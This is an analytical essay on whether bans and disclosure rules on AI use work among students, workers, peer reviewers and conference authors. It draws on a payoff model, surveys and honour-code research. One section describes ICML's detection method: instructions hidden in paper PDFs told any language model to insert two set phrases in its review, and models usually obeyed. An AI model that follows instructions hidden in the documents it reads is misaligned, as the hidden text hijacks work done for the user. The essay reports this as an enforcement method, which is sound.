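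The payoff model can include this penalty. Let *s* be what a person loses when others learn that she uses AI, and ignore the small chance that they see through her if she hides it. Without any ban she gets *b* − *s* from using AI openly and *b* − *c* from hiding it, so she hides it whenever *s* is greater than *c*. A ban adds the official penalty, and she now prefers hiding to openness when

(*dO* − *dK*)·*F* + *s* > *c*.

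In the earlier example, the burden of hiding her chatbot use was 2. If the loss of face from being open about it would be 3, she hides it even where her lecturer permits it, and lifting a ban will not change that. If the loss of face would be only 1, she hides it only because of the ban, since she would rather be open when there is no official penalty. A university that wants to know how much hiding its ban has caused has to identify students of the second kind, because a count of everyone who hides AI use includes both.

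Stigma can reduce AI use as well as lead people to hide it. A student may avoid AI if she hates the thought of classmates finding out, or would feel ashamed even if nobody did. Use could therefore fall after a ban because of the disapproval the ban expresses, even if its penalty has no effect.

### At work

Workers admit to hiding AI use on a similar scale. In a 2025 survey covering 47 countries by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI. That figure includes employees at workplaces that forbid AI and at workplaces that allow it, and the experiments on colleagues' judgements suggest that many would hide their use under either policy.

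A 2026 survey by PagerDuty comes closer to measuring breaches. Of the 1,250 people polled, 66% had used AI tools that they thought their employer prohibited. PagerDuty sells software for managing IT failures, so it benefits from alarming figures about uncontrolled technology. But if the figure is even roughly right, many people ignored these bans and were willing to tell a pollster so. The bans may still have reduced use. If 90% of the same people would have used the tools without a ban, the bans stopped about a quarter of them, but if only 66% would have, the bans stopped nobody.

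Employees often do not know their employer's AI rules, so what they think is banned may differ from what is. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews in one software organisation, where 59 of the 65 people who answered a standard set of questions either knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details. That was true of 31 of the 36 who used AI most often and 28 of the 29 who used it less. A rule that most staff cannot describe is unlikely to explain who uses AI and who does not. Staff who wrongly believe that a tool is forbidden may also hide a use that their employer would accept.

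Neither the KPMG nor the PagerDuty figure compares firms that ban AI with firms that allow it, or one firm before and after a ban. Comparing two firms would not settle much either, because use can vary widely even within one organisation. In Verì's organisation, the share of frequent users ranged from one in five people in one team to five in seven in another, though some of that 51-point difference is bound to be chance because the teams were so small. The gap in Gallup's survey between students at schools that prohibit AI and students at schools that neither prohibit nor discourage it was smaller, at about 45 points. An employer could learn more by introducing a ban in half of its teams, chosen at random, and running an anonymous list experiment in all of them a few months later.

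## What happened when journals and conferences restricted AI?

Scientific publishing offers evidence that doesn't rely on what people say about themselves, as even a randomised trial in an office would. Publishers keep dated copies of the manuscripts and reviews they receive, so researchers can run today's detectors on texts from before and after a rule changed. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on AI bans, meaning a change that researchers did not arrange but can study almost as if they had.

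### A ban for reviewers at ten cancer journals

In late 2023 the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) barred its journals' peer reviewers from using generative AI. Two of its staff, Evanko and Di Natale, tested 29,544 reviewer comments that ten of the journals received between 2021 and 2024 for AI-generated text in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. They used the detector Pangram, according to Science Integrity Digest's *Peer Review Congress Chicago* (2025). It wrongly flagged four of the 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the later flags should be genuine.

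Flags on reviewer comments had been rising since early 2023. They fell in the quarter when the ban arrived, then resumed rising in a straight line. Evanko and Di Natale report a fall of more than 50%, "from 46 to 34", but those numbers give a fall of only 26%. The figures could both be right if 46 and 34 are counts and the share of comments flagged fell by half. That would require the journals to have received about 50% more comments that quarter, and the yearly totals suggest a steady 1,800 to 1,900 per quarter. Unless one of the counts is a misprint, flags fell by about a quarter. A drop that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed.

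In 2024 the software flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 a quarter and nearly twice the number just before the ban. Perhaps reviewers obeyed at first and stopped once they noticed that nothing happened to people who didn't. Under the payoff model, people would do this if they lowered their estimate of the chance of being caught. But the ban could also have kept working while AI use grew everywhere. If 8% of comments would have contained AI text in 2024 without the ban, it prevented 40% of the use. We can't tell which happened without a comparison group of similar reviewers who faced no ban. Authors who submitted to the same journals are a poor substitute. In 2024, 23% of their abstracts contained AI text, but many of these authors were writing in a foreign language and had more to gain from help.

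Alves (2025) recalls in *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* that much of the audience doubted the detector when Evanko presented these results. There were only four false flags, which removes most of the worry about innocent reviewers. Missed breaches are a bigger problem for measuring the ban's effect. In a test by Saha and colleagues, Pangram classified about three-quarters of the AI-polished reviews as human-written, so some reviewers may have avoided being counted by using AI to polish their reviews instead of pasting in AI text.

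The thirteen journals of the JAMA Network, an American medical publisher, ask every reviewer whether they used AI, although their guidance forbids it. Between September 2023 and May 2025, reviewers answered yes for 250 of 42,611 reviews, or 0.6%, according to the programme of the Peer Review Congress (2025), a meeting for research on scientific publishing. If JAMA's reviewers used AI as often as the cancer journals' reviewers did in 2024, about seven in eight of those who broke the rule did not disclose it. They may have used it less, since the two groups work in different fields.

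Reviewers who said they used AI also seem to differ from those whose AI use is detected by software. Editors rated 94% of the declared AI reviews as very good or excellent, compared with 91% of the others. At the cancer journals, reviews with detected AI text had slightly lower ratings than the rest. Reviewers who use AI carefully may have less to fear from admitting it.

All these figures concern the text of reviews, but journals often ban AI reviewing to protect confidentiality. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* explains that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal still prohibit it mainly because uploading a manuscript to an AI platform shares a confidential document. A detector that checks the review's text cannot catch a reviewer who uploads the manuscript but writes the review herself.

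### Policies at 5,000 journals

Most journals ask authors to declare their use of AI and do not ban it. The largest study of such policies, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026), covers the rules of 5,114 leading journals and the abstracts of 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI and two allowed it without conditions.

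He and Bu estimated the share of AI text in large groups of abstracts from how often different adjectives appeared. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of a journal group's abstracts, a mixture of 20% AI and 80% human writing would explain that. The actual method finds the mixture that best fits all the adjectives at once. It can't show whether a particular paper contains AI text, but it works reasonably well for trends. Three other methods, including a list of 110 words typical of AI text, gave similar trends.

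AI text grew at the same pace in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu conclude that the policies have not restrained AI use, but their design can't quite support that because they did not know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having had it all along. If many policies were recent, growth would look parallel even if the policies worked from the day they began. He and Bu accept that effects may not have shown up yet.

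A bigger problem is that rising AI use mostly does not break these policies. Nearly all the journals that required disclosure allowed AI for writing and editing, and the method cannot distinguish text polished by a chatbot from text written by one. Bans make up fewer than 1% of the policies, too few to analyse separately. The study therefore tests disclosure rules, and the relevant figure is how many authors declared their AI use.

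In a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. The share of papers doing so rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to only 0.43% two years later, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. About two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with an AI policy, and roughly the same share of all journals had one, so requiring disclosure seems to have made little difference.

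The ratio of 40 to 1 probably overstates how secretive authors are. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments, but some journals ask for the declaration in a cover letter or on the submission form, which readers never see. Authors disclose more when a form asks them directly. In 2024, 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group's medical journals disclosed AI use, according to the Peer Review Congress programme, and disclosure at JAMA rose from 1.6% to 4.2% between September 2023 and May 2025.

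These rates are still well below actual use. At the cancer journals, fewer than a quarter of the authors whose text Pangram flagged had disclosed using AI, according to Science Integrity Digest. In a survey of reviewers for the *Chinese Medical Journal*, 93 of 159 said they used AI to write papers, and only 27 of the 93 had ever declared it. Depending on the method, then, between 70% and 97.5% of users did not disclose their AI use.

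He and Bu describe authors as cautious, and attribute their silence to confusion about what they must declare and fear that editors and reviewers will think less of them. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that he would call the silence "a lie". Glynn wants journals to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody knows where it ends. "Lie" fits an author who ticks "no" on a form better than one who never noticed the rule, and the published papers don't show which happened. Authors do have some reason for fear, because the AACR's journals were more likely to reject a manuscript before review if its abstract contained AI text, although those papers may have been worse.

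### Reviewers who agreed to the ban

The machine learning conference ICML ran a much clearer test in 2026, because its ban applied only to reviewers who had accepted it. ICML had two policies: Policy A prohibited the use of language models in reviewing, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers said which policy they preferred, and authors could insist that their paper go only to Policy A reviewers if they were willing to review under Policy A themselves. ICML warned that reviewers who broke the rules could lose their own submissions.

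In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the conference organisers report that they assigned Policy A, which banned language models, only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either policy. They caught 506 of these reviewers using a language model, in 795 reviews.

To detect AI-written reviews without an AI detector, they picked two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A person reading the paper would not see the instruction, but if a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and copied out the answer, the review usually contained both phrases. There are more than 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use the right one by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review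 in the whole conference at 0.0001, and somebody checked each flagged review by hand in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

The penalties depended on whether a reviewer's own papers were at stake. ICML requires many authors to review in return for having their papers considered. Of the 506 reviewers it caught, 398 were reviewing on those terms. ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions, which also penalized their co-authors. The other 108 had no papers to lose in this way. ICML deleted all flagged reviews and removed any reviewer caught using AI in more than half of their reviews.

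The 795 reviews are a lower bound on the number of breaches. The trap worked only if the reviewer gave the PDF to a model, the model followed the hidden instructions, and the phrases stayed in the submitted review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. A reviewer who reworded the answer, or who asked a chatbot for weaknesses and wrote them up herself, would usually have gone undetected. People could also find and remove the hidden text, and the method was public knowledge for almost all of the review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

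The 795 make up about 1% of all the reviews at ICML, and it would be easy to conclude that 99% of reviewers kept their word. But the 1% includes reviews written under Policy B in the total, and those could not break a ban that did not apply to them. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many reviews people wrote under Policy A. The breach rate among those bound by the ban is

breach rate = 1% / (share of reviews under the ban × share of breaches caught).

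The table works this out for some possible values.

| Share of all reviews written under the ban | Trap caught every breach | Trap caught four in five | Trap caught one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 6.7% |

I would not put much weight on any single cell, but even at the highest figure, four in five reviews complied with a rule that most reviewers could have broken safely. They may have complied because they had agreed to the rule, which means a higher moral cost *m* in the payoff model.

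The trap detected only 51 of the 506 reviewers using a model in more than half of their reviews. Someone who pasted every paper into a chatbot would probably have triggered it for more than half of the papers, so most of those caught seem to have followed the rule for some papers and broken it for others.

At ICLR, another AI conference, Pangram (2025) judged 21% of about 70,000 reviews to be AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it. The gap between 21% and 1% isn't a good measure of the effect of ICML's ban, because Pangram's software is designed to detect AI writing of any kind, while ICML's trap caught only careless copying. ICML's organisers reserved the right to assign some reviewers to a policy at random. If they did, they could compare how often the hidden phrases turned up under each policy, which would give the best estimate so far of a ban's effect.

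### A signed promise at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. In 2026 the track's chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The chairs then ran the 969 submissions through Pangram (NeurIPS, 2026).

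The software splits a paper into passages and checks each one separately. At its usual setting of about 300 words per passage, it flagged every passage in 28% of the papers. The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences could get a long passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words and set the following thresholds.

| Share of passages flagged | Other evidence | Result | Papers |
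|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers in the track, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI, or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Authors asked for proof | 123 |

The chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, with no ordinary right of appeal. The other 123 sets of authors had until 15 June to show they had followed the rule.

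The 22 papers in the third row show that authors fared better if they disclosed AI use. By the chairs' figures, about 600 papers had at least half of their passages flagged, so roughly 300 of them faced no action. Under these thresholds, their authors must have declared some AI use. They may still have broken the rule, but authors with the same scores who denied using AI lost their papers.

The rule allowed AI only for polishing, a kind of rule that Saha and colleagues judged unenforceable for peer reviews. The chairs therefore acted only on extreme scores, which protects honest authors but lets through many who broke the rule. When they tested ten papers that ChatGPT had written, only seven reached the 90% threshold. They also had a model edit ten passages from papers published in 2022 in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. With only ten passages, though, the true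 rate of wrong flags could be as high as about 25%. An honest author's paper would be rejected only if most of it were wrongly flagged, which is much less likely unless the whole text had the same heavy polishing.

The chairs also tested the previous year's papers and those from another NeurIPS track, on datasets and evaluation, which the rule did not cover. At the usual setting, the share of position papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026. In the other track it rose from 0.8% to 9.3%. The share therefore rose by more percentage points where the rule applied, but by a smaller multiple (less than four, against more than eleven). This comparison can't show whether the rule affected AI writing, but it does show that a signed promise didn't keep most AI-written papers out.

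The chairs also put the burden of proof on authors in the 80% to 90% group, whereas a British university has to establish that a student cheated. These authors needed an online copy of the paper with its version history, a version from before any AI edits that already contained the substance, and an analysis showing that the edits had added nothing new. An honest author who had kept no old drafts would struggle to provide this. The chairs argue that volunteer reviewers should not have to tell borderline cases apart, and they expect keeping such records to become normal.

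### Rules that become checkable later

Reviewers at ICML and authors at NeurIPS probably thought that nobody could check what they had done. But their texts can be tested long after submission, with new tools they could not have prepared for. The chatbot user in the payoff model hid her use when the chance of a flag was 4%, but would have complied if it had been above 6%. If she believes there is a further 5% chance that someone will test her text later with a better tool, her total risk is about 9%, and she complies even though today's detector hasn't changed.

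Late checks can enforce a rule only while the rule-maker still has something to withhold. ICML and NeurIPS acted before they had accepted any papers. The cancer journals' analysis covered reviews from earlier years, when the reviewers had long since finished, so it could only count cases. Late checks can also be unfair to people who thought a rule was only a statement of good intentions because nobody had ever enforced it. ICML and NeurIPS had at least announced their penalties in advance, so only the checking came as a surprise.

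Other institutions require either more evidence or less before they act. While selecting papers for its 2026 conference, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to pick out papers and reviews for a closer look, and would punish people only where senior reviewers found something concrete, such as invented references. Signatories of *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review any paper whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They accept that this is an imperfect sign and require only reasonable grounds, and an author they turn down has no finding to appeal.

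A surprise check also works less well once people know about it. ICML's reviewers can now search a PDF for hidden instructions or give the chatbot a clean copy of the text. If ICML repeats the check in 2027 and catches far fewer people, some will have stopped using AI and others will have learned to avoid detection. To find out how many did each, the organisers would have to test the same reviews with a second, unannounced check.

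## What makes people obey, or admit breaking, a rule that cannot be checked?

Most ICML reviewers seem to have kept a promise they could have broken with little risk, while many NeurIPS authors signed a similar promise and probably ignored it. An unenforceable ban is worth having only if enough people obey it anyway, as most of the reviewers seem to have done.

One argument for such bans is that a rule can change behavior even when nobody checks it. A student who would never break her word may use a chatbot if nobody has asked her not to. In the payoff model, breaking a rule has a moral cost, *m*, that she would not face without the rule. With the starting numbers, she obeys if *m* is above 5, even though hidden use has only a 4% chance of being flagged.

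A rule also lets an institution act when a breach comes to light by accident. One student admitted relying on Chegg and another admitted using AI for a dissertation, and these admissions mattered only because there were rules against both. ICML could reject papers over what its hidden phrases revealed only because the reviewers had agreed not to use a language model.

But if few people obey for reasons other than fear, the ban mostly puts honest people at a disadvantage, as Corbin, Dawson and Liu suspect. Honour codes have been a test of this for more than a century.

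### Honour codes

Under an honour code, students promise not to cheat, and the code often relies on them to report anyone who does. From 1893, Princeton students signed a pledge on every exam paper, had to report suspected cheating, and sat their exams without a teacher supervising.

Much of the evidence in favour of honour codes comes from Donald McCabe, who surveyed American students about cheating for more than two decades. He and Linda Treviño questioned 6,096 students at 31 colleges, 14 of which had honour codes, for a study reprinted as *Academic dishonesty* (2017). Students at the colleges with codes admitted to less cheating. A later survey of over 12,000 students on 48 campuses found that cheating on tests was up to half lower where there was a code. Cheating on written work, which is the better guide to AI bans, was only a quarter to a third lower.

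These studies compare colleges that chose to have a code with colleges that did not. The 31-college study drew first on institutions that had attended a conference on honour systems, so it probably included some of the most committed. In The Observer's *Research examines cheating* (2005), McCabe said he had been "a great believer" that codes would explain cheating on all campuses, "but I was wrong", and that a college's "cheating culture" mattered most. *Cheating in academic institutions*, an earlier review of a decade's research that he wrote with Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield, concluded that the strongest influence on cheating was what students thought their peers did. That is bad news for AI bans if students elsewhere are like those in the Chicago survey, who thought that nearly all their classmates used AI.

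Students are often reluctant to report one another. In a 1999 survey by McCabe, summarised in Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report*, 30% of students at colleges with honour codes said they would report someone they saw cheating in a major exam, compared with 13% at colleges without them. If the cheat was a friend, the figures fell to 6% and 2%.

Actual reports are even rarer. Students reported two of the 136 honour code violations that Stanford recorded in 2018–19 and none of the 393 it recorded in 2020–21, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026). In a 2025 survey of 501 graduating seniors at Princeton, 45% knew of a violation and had not reported it, and 0.4%, or about two people, had reported one, according to AACRAO's *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code*.

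Princeton's faculty voted on 11 May 2026, with one vote against, to supervise all in-class exams. Students had also asked for the change. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) explains that classmates can't easily notice a chatbot on a small device, and that students fear online shaming if they report anyone openly. But the Stanford figures come from before ChatGPT, so the system of students reporting each other was already failing before AI made cheating harder to see.

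### Do pledges work on their own?

A pledge could still work without the reporting, but the best-known evidence for one turned out to be wrong. A 2012 paper claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top instead of at the bottom. Its five authors and two others later tested the idea again. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports that it failed in five related experiments and in a direct repeat of one of the originals. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines behavioural research, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data from the 2012 paper's field experiment. The journal retracted that paper in September 2021 (Many Co-Authors, *Living #100*).

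Those failures concern where people sign. Results on whether signing helps at all are mixed. In the largest test, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Ten of the 21 oaths tested raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other eleven made no significant difference.

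Classroom results are less encouraging. *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* reports a randomised trial in which students who had to acknowledge an honesty statement did no differently in an exam from those who did not. Marks are only a rough measure of cheating, because a statement might stop a few cheats without changing the average much. Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky (2019), in *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?*, measured copying more directly. They checked whether students' multiple-choice answers matched those of the people beside them more closely than those of people they could not have copied from. Students who had signed a no-cheating declaration copied more. The increase came from students of below-average ability, and the researchers suspect that having to promise irritated them and made cheating seem common.

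Wording may explain part of the disagreement. In *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance*, Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2026) gave 1,232 online participants word puzzles with a reward for solving them. Some first saw one of 45 short encouraging messages, most of which did not mention cheating. Among those who saw a message, 19% cheated on every puzzle, compared with 33% of those who saw none, and 63% never cheated, compared with 53%. The share who cheated on some but not all puzzles was higher with a message, at 18% compared with 14%, so the messages probably led some people to cheat less without stopping entirely. Messages based on different psychological theories worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show why they worked.

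How people see the lie also matters. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced by 70% the lies that benefited the liar at someone else's expense, but had no significant effect on lies that left both sides better off. A student who thinks that nobody loses when a chatbot tidies her essay is closer to the second case.

In the model, a pledge can raise or lower the moral cost *m*, depending on how good it is. In the earlier example of 100 chatbot users, a penalty of 100 made half of them comply. If a pledge adds 1 to everyone's moral cost, 60 comply, and if it irritates them enough to subtract 1, only 40 do. A gain of ten percentage points would be slightly larger than the gain from the best oath in the tax game.

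### Whether people accept the rule-maker's authority

People also obey rules because they think whoever made them had the right to. The psychologist Tom Tyler tested this in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their sense of right and wrong and their belief that the police and courts were legitimate authorities were better predictors of how far they said they obeyed the law than their estimate of the chance of being caught. They judged legitimacy largely by whether the authorities treated people fairly, even when the outcome went against them.

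Tyler relied on self-reports, and people who regularly break the law may criticize the police to justify doing so. But his findings are more relevant to AI bans than most research on crime, because the offenses he studied include littering and minor shoplifting, which are hard to detect.

If Tyler is right, a university that punishes students because of a detector score lowers *m* for everyone who hears about the case, not only for those it wrongly accuses. Teachers who use AI themselves may also lower *m*. Many of the American school staff surveyed in *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) used it for planning and paperwork while worrying that pupils used it to cheat. There can be good reasons to let teachers use AI where pupils may not, since a teacher is not trying to learn how to write a lesson plan, but pupils will accept the difference more readily if someone explains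 it. ICML went further and let reviewers say which rule they preferred.

### Letting people declare their use

Universities are moving from bans to disclosure rules. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, used a language model to analyse 31,692 course syllabuses from a large public university in Texas, dated 2021 to 2025. The share that included an instruction to acknowledge AI use rose from 1% in early 2023 to 29% by the end of 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026). Chirikov suggests that bans tend not to last "possibly because they are hard to enforce".

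Bans persist, but they now depend on the task. Of the policies that mention drafting or revising, 79% forbid using AI for it, compared with 17% of those that mention editing or proofreading. Detectors are weakest at the boundary between these two kinds of task. Syllabuses cannot show what students did.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, work out when a disclosure rule is worthwhile. They model an online platform, such as YouTube, that takes a share of each creator's earnings. A creator can make a video by hand, use AI and declare it, or use AI and hide it. AI cuts her costs, but the result may be better or worse than her own work. Viewers value a video less if it has an AI label, and this drop is much larger for some creators than for others. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI use, it penalizes her, and viewers value her work even less because of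 the deception.

A creator earns 1 from a video made by hand, before the platform takes its share, *r*. Let *q* be the quality of AI work, *h* the fraction of its value that viewers still see once it is labeled, *t* the fraction of that remaining value left after they learn she hid her use of AI, *d* the chance that the platform catches her, and *P* the penalty.

| Choice | What the creator earns |
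|---|---|
| Work by hand | (1 − *r*) − cost by hand |
| Use AI and declare it | (1 − *r*) × *h* × *q* − cost with AI |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − *r*) × [*d* × (*h* × *t* × *q* − *P*) + (1 − *d*) × *q*] − cost with AI |

Suppose AI work is as good as work by hand (*q* = 1) and costs half as much (0.25 instead of 0.5), and the other parameters take the values that Wu and colleagues plot (*r* = 0.3, *t* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.6). With no penalty, 51% of creators work by hand, 26% use AI and hide it, and 23% use AI and declare it. Those who work by hand have the viewers who mind AI most, and those who declare it have the viewers who mind least. A penalty of 0.11 is just enough to end the hiding. About half of those who hid their AI use then switch to working by hand, and the rest declare it.

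The platform gains from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both intermediate. If AI halves the cost of producing work, the platform gains when AI work is between about 0.64 and 1.37 times as good as work done by hand. The next table holds that ratio at 1.2 and varies the cost saving.

| How much AI cuts the cost | Platform's income per creator with a disclosure rule | Without one |
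|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| 50% | 0.289 | 0.282 |
| 95% | 0.247 | 0.252 |

The platform's earnings depend on what viewers think of a video, not on how much money its creator saves. In the middle row, creators whose viewers dislike AI would use it anyway because it is cheap, and the disclosure rule stops many of them. When AI saves little, few of these creators are tempted to use it, and the rule mainly deters good AI work. When AI costs almost nothing, nearly everyone uses it, and the platform loses more viewer goodwill by labelling it all than it gains from the few creators who return to working by hand.

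As AI improves further, the platform's best penalty falls to zero. When AI is twice as good as work by hand and costs are halved, nobody works by hand, and 77% of creators hide their AI use while 23% declare it. The platform would then do better without the rule. Wu and colleagues also find that creators as a group always earn less under a disclosure rule.

A university, by contrast, wants to know what a student can do, so it would not drop a rule because AI essays had become excellent. The model also assumes that an innocent creator can always clear her name by a free appeal, which no student can count on. The model's pattern of who declares AI use is more likely to hold at universities. People declare it when they have little to lose by doing so, and the users a lecturer would most like to know about have the most reason to keep quiet.

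A false declaration is as hard to detect as a breach of a ban, so a disclosure rule does not change *dK*, the chance that hidden use gets flagged. It does remove the penalty and the guilt from open use, which is then worth *b* − *s*, the benefit minus the loss of face. With the starting numbers, declaring is worth 10 − *s* and hiding is worth 1, so our chatbot user would declare unless the loss of face were above 9. But those numbers apply only if she feels guilty about hiding, has to work at it and fears a penalty. If none of that is true, hiding is worth the full 10, and the slightest embarrassment is enough to keep her from declaring. The scientific authors He and Bu studied were in roughly that position, and they hardly ever declared their AI use.

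Avi Staiman, who has trained researchers across Europe to use AI, gives a similar account in The Scholarly Kitchen. Authors tell him they don't disclose AI use mainly because a single hostile editor or reviewer could sink their paper. Others find the rules unclear or the paperwork too long, and some know that nobody checks. One researcher doesn't report AI help with anything he could have done himself. Staiman's company, which sells editing and translation to academics, has seen a surge in requests to remove the traces of AI from texts. Such services lower *c*, the burden of hiding.

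Requiring a declaration at least means that people who hide their AI use have to lie, and some are less willing to lie than to ignore a line in a syllabus. They also can't credibly claim they didn't know the rule. At NeurIPS, some authors with middling detector scores lost their papers because they had denied using AI.

### Going easier on people who own up

A rule-maker can also reward people for admitting a breach, as the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose an offender has a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, so she expects to lose $100 on average. If she can report herself and pay slightly less than $100 instead, she will. She has practically no more reason to offend than before, and the authorities save the cost of investigating her.

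This would lower *F* for people who come forward and leave it unchanged for everyone else. In the model, someone hiding AI use expects to lose 4 in penalties and loses another 2 by hiding it, so she would rather admit it if the penalty for doing so were below 6. A penalty just under 6 would leave AI use worth about 1 to her, as before, so the reduction would not lead more people to break the rule.

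The drawback is that the penalty for confessing has to be very small. If the normal penalty is 100, the university must cut it by about 94% before anyone has a reason to confess. The harder a breach is to detect, the smaller the penalty for admitting it has to be, and if a student would also lose her friends' respect by confessing, even a full pardon may not be enough. Universities would mostly gain information. They would not save much on investigations, since they investigate few hidden breaches now.

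The University of Virginia's honour code long had one punishment, expulsion, but students changed it in 2023 so that those who admitted guilt could take two semesters away or propose a way to make amends, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. Two semesters away is much milder than expulsion, but still far too harsh to persuade a student who expects to go undetected to confess.

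It also matters when a lighter penalty for confessing is offered. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the offender comes forward before anyone suspects her. An offer made after a detector has flagged a student also tempts innocent students to confess, because they may prefer a small certain penalty to the risk of a large one. Bob Ottilie, a Stanford alumnus and critic of the university's disciplinary process, argues that its presumption of guilt already drives students to plead guilty.

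Aviation has the best-known scheme for encouraging people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their altitude. A crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could ground them, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

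NASA removes names from the reports before using them. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days. These protections reduce both *F* and *s* in the model. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send in about 100,000 reports a year, and NASA has used them to issue many safety warnings.

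No controlled comparison has shown how many accidents NASA's aviation reporting system prevents. NASA also warns that the reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. More important for AI bans, the waiver of penalties covers only inadvertent violations. A student who disguises a chatbot's essay breaks the rule on purpose, unlike a pilot who misreads an altitude, and a scheme that protected deliberate breaches would come close to repealing the rule. A similar waiver would suit people who broke a vague AI rule by accident, or a university that wanted to learn how students use AI and was willing not to punish those who told it.

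### Changing what is checked

The remaining option is to ask for something a teacher can observe. Supervising an exam raises *dK*. If the chance that hidden use is flagged rises from 4% to 30%, hiding is worth −25 to our chatbot user and she complies easily. Supervision can also lower *f*, the risk to the innocent, because a witness can clear a student as well as accuse her. Students at Randolph College in Virginia can choose to sit tests in a supervised room, and the psychologist Holly Tatum told Inside Higher Ed that many do so because nobody can then accuse them.

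The evidence that supervision reduces cheating is more mixed than the model implies. Researchers in Hangzhou and Toronto randomly assigned more than 700 students to take real exams with or without a teacher watching. *OISE co-led research challenges long-held assumptions about exam supervision and academic integrity* (King, 2024) reports cheating rates as low as 7.9% without a teacher and 22.7% with one. Reminders about integrity lowered both rates. Another field study of 296 students in four classes found more cheating in unsupervised exams, even though some students had just heard that their teachers trusted them. Trust may reduce cheating in some places and not in others, and neither result shows what happens when students can photograph a question and get the answer from their phones.

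Before ChatGPT, leaving students unsupervised during exams may have had little effect on grades. Researchers at Iowa State University (2023) found that unsupervised online exams ranked students much as supervised ones did. Their data came from one university, and the rankings could have stayed similar even if most students cheated a little.

A return to paper exams can also appear to reduce cheating more than it does. *Stepping back from a digital age* describes an engineering course that replaced digital exams with paper ones in summer 2024 and found no cheating in a small first group. But the switch also removed what staff had called "irrefutable" ways of detecting misconduct, so some of the improvement could be cheating that went undetected.

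Supervision is also harder in large classes. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who runs the academic integrity office at the University of California, San Diego, calls it a "medium-security" measure. Staff can check identity cards and look for phones and smart glasses in a class of 30, but in a class of 600, with ten minutes between exams, they can hardly check who is there. Supervising exams also doesn't stop students from using AI on coursework. At Princeton, 28% of the seniors surveyed had used ChatGPT on an assignment that expressly prohibited it, more than double the share a year earlier.

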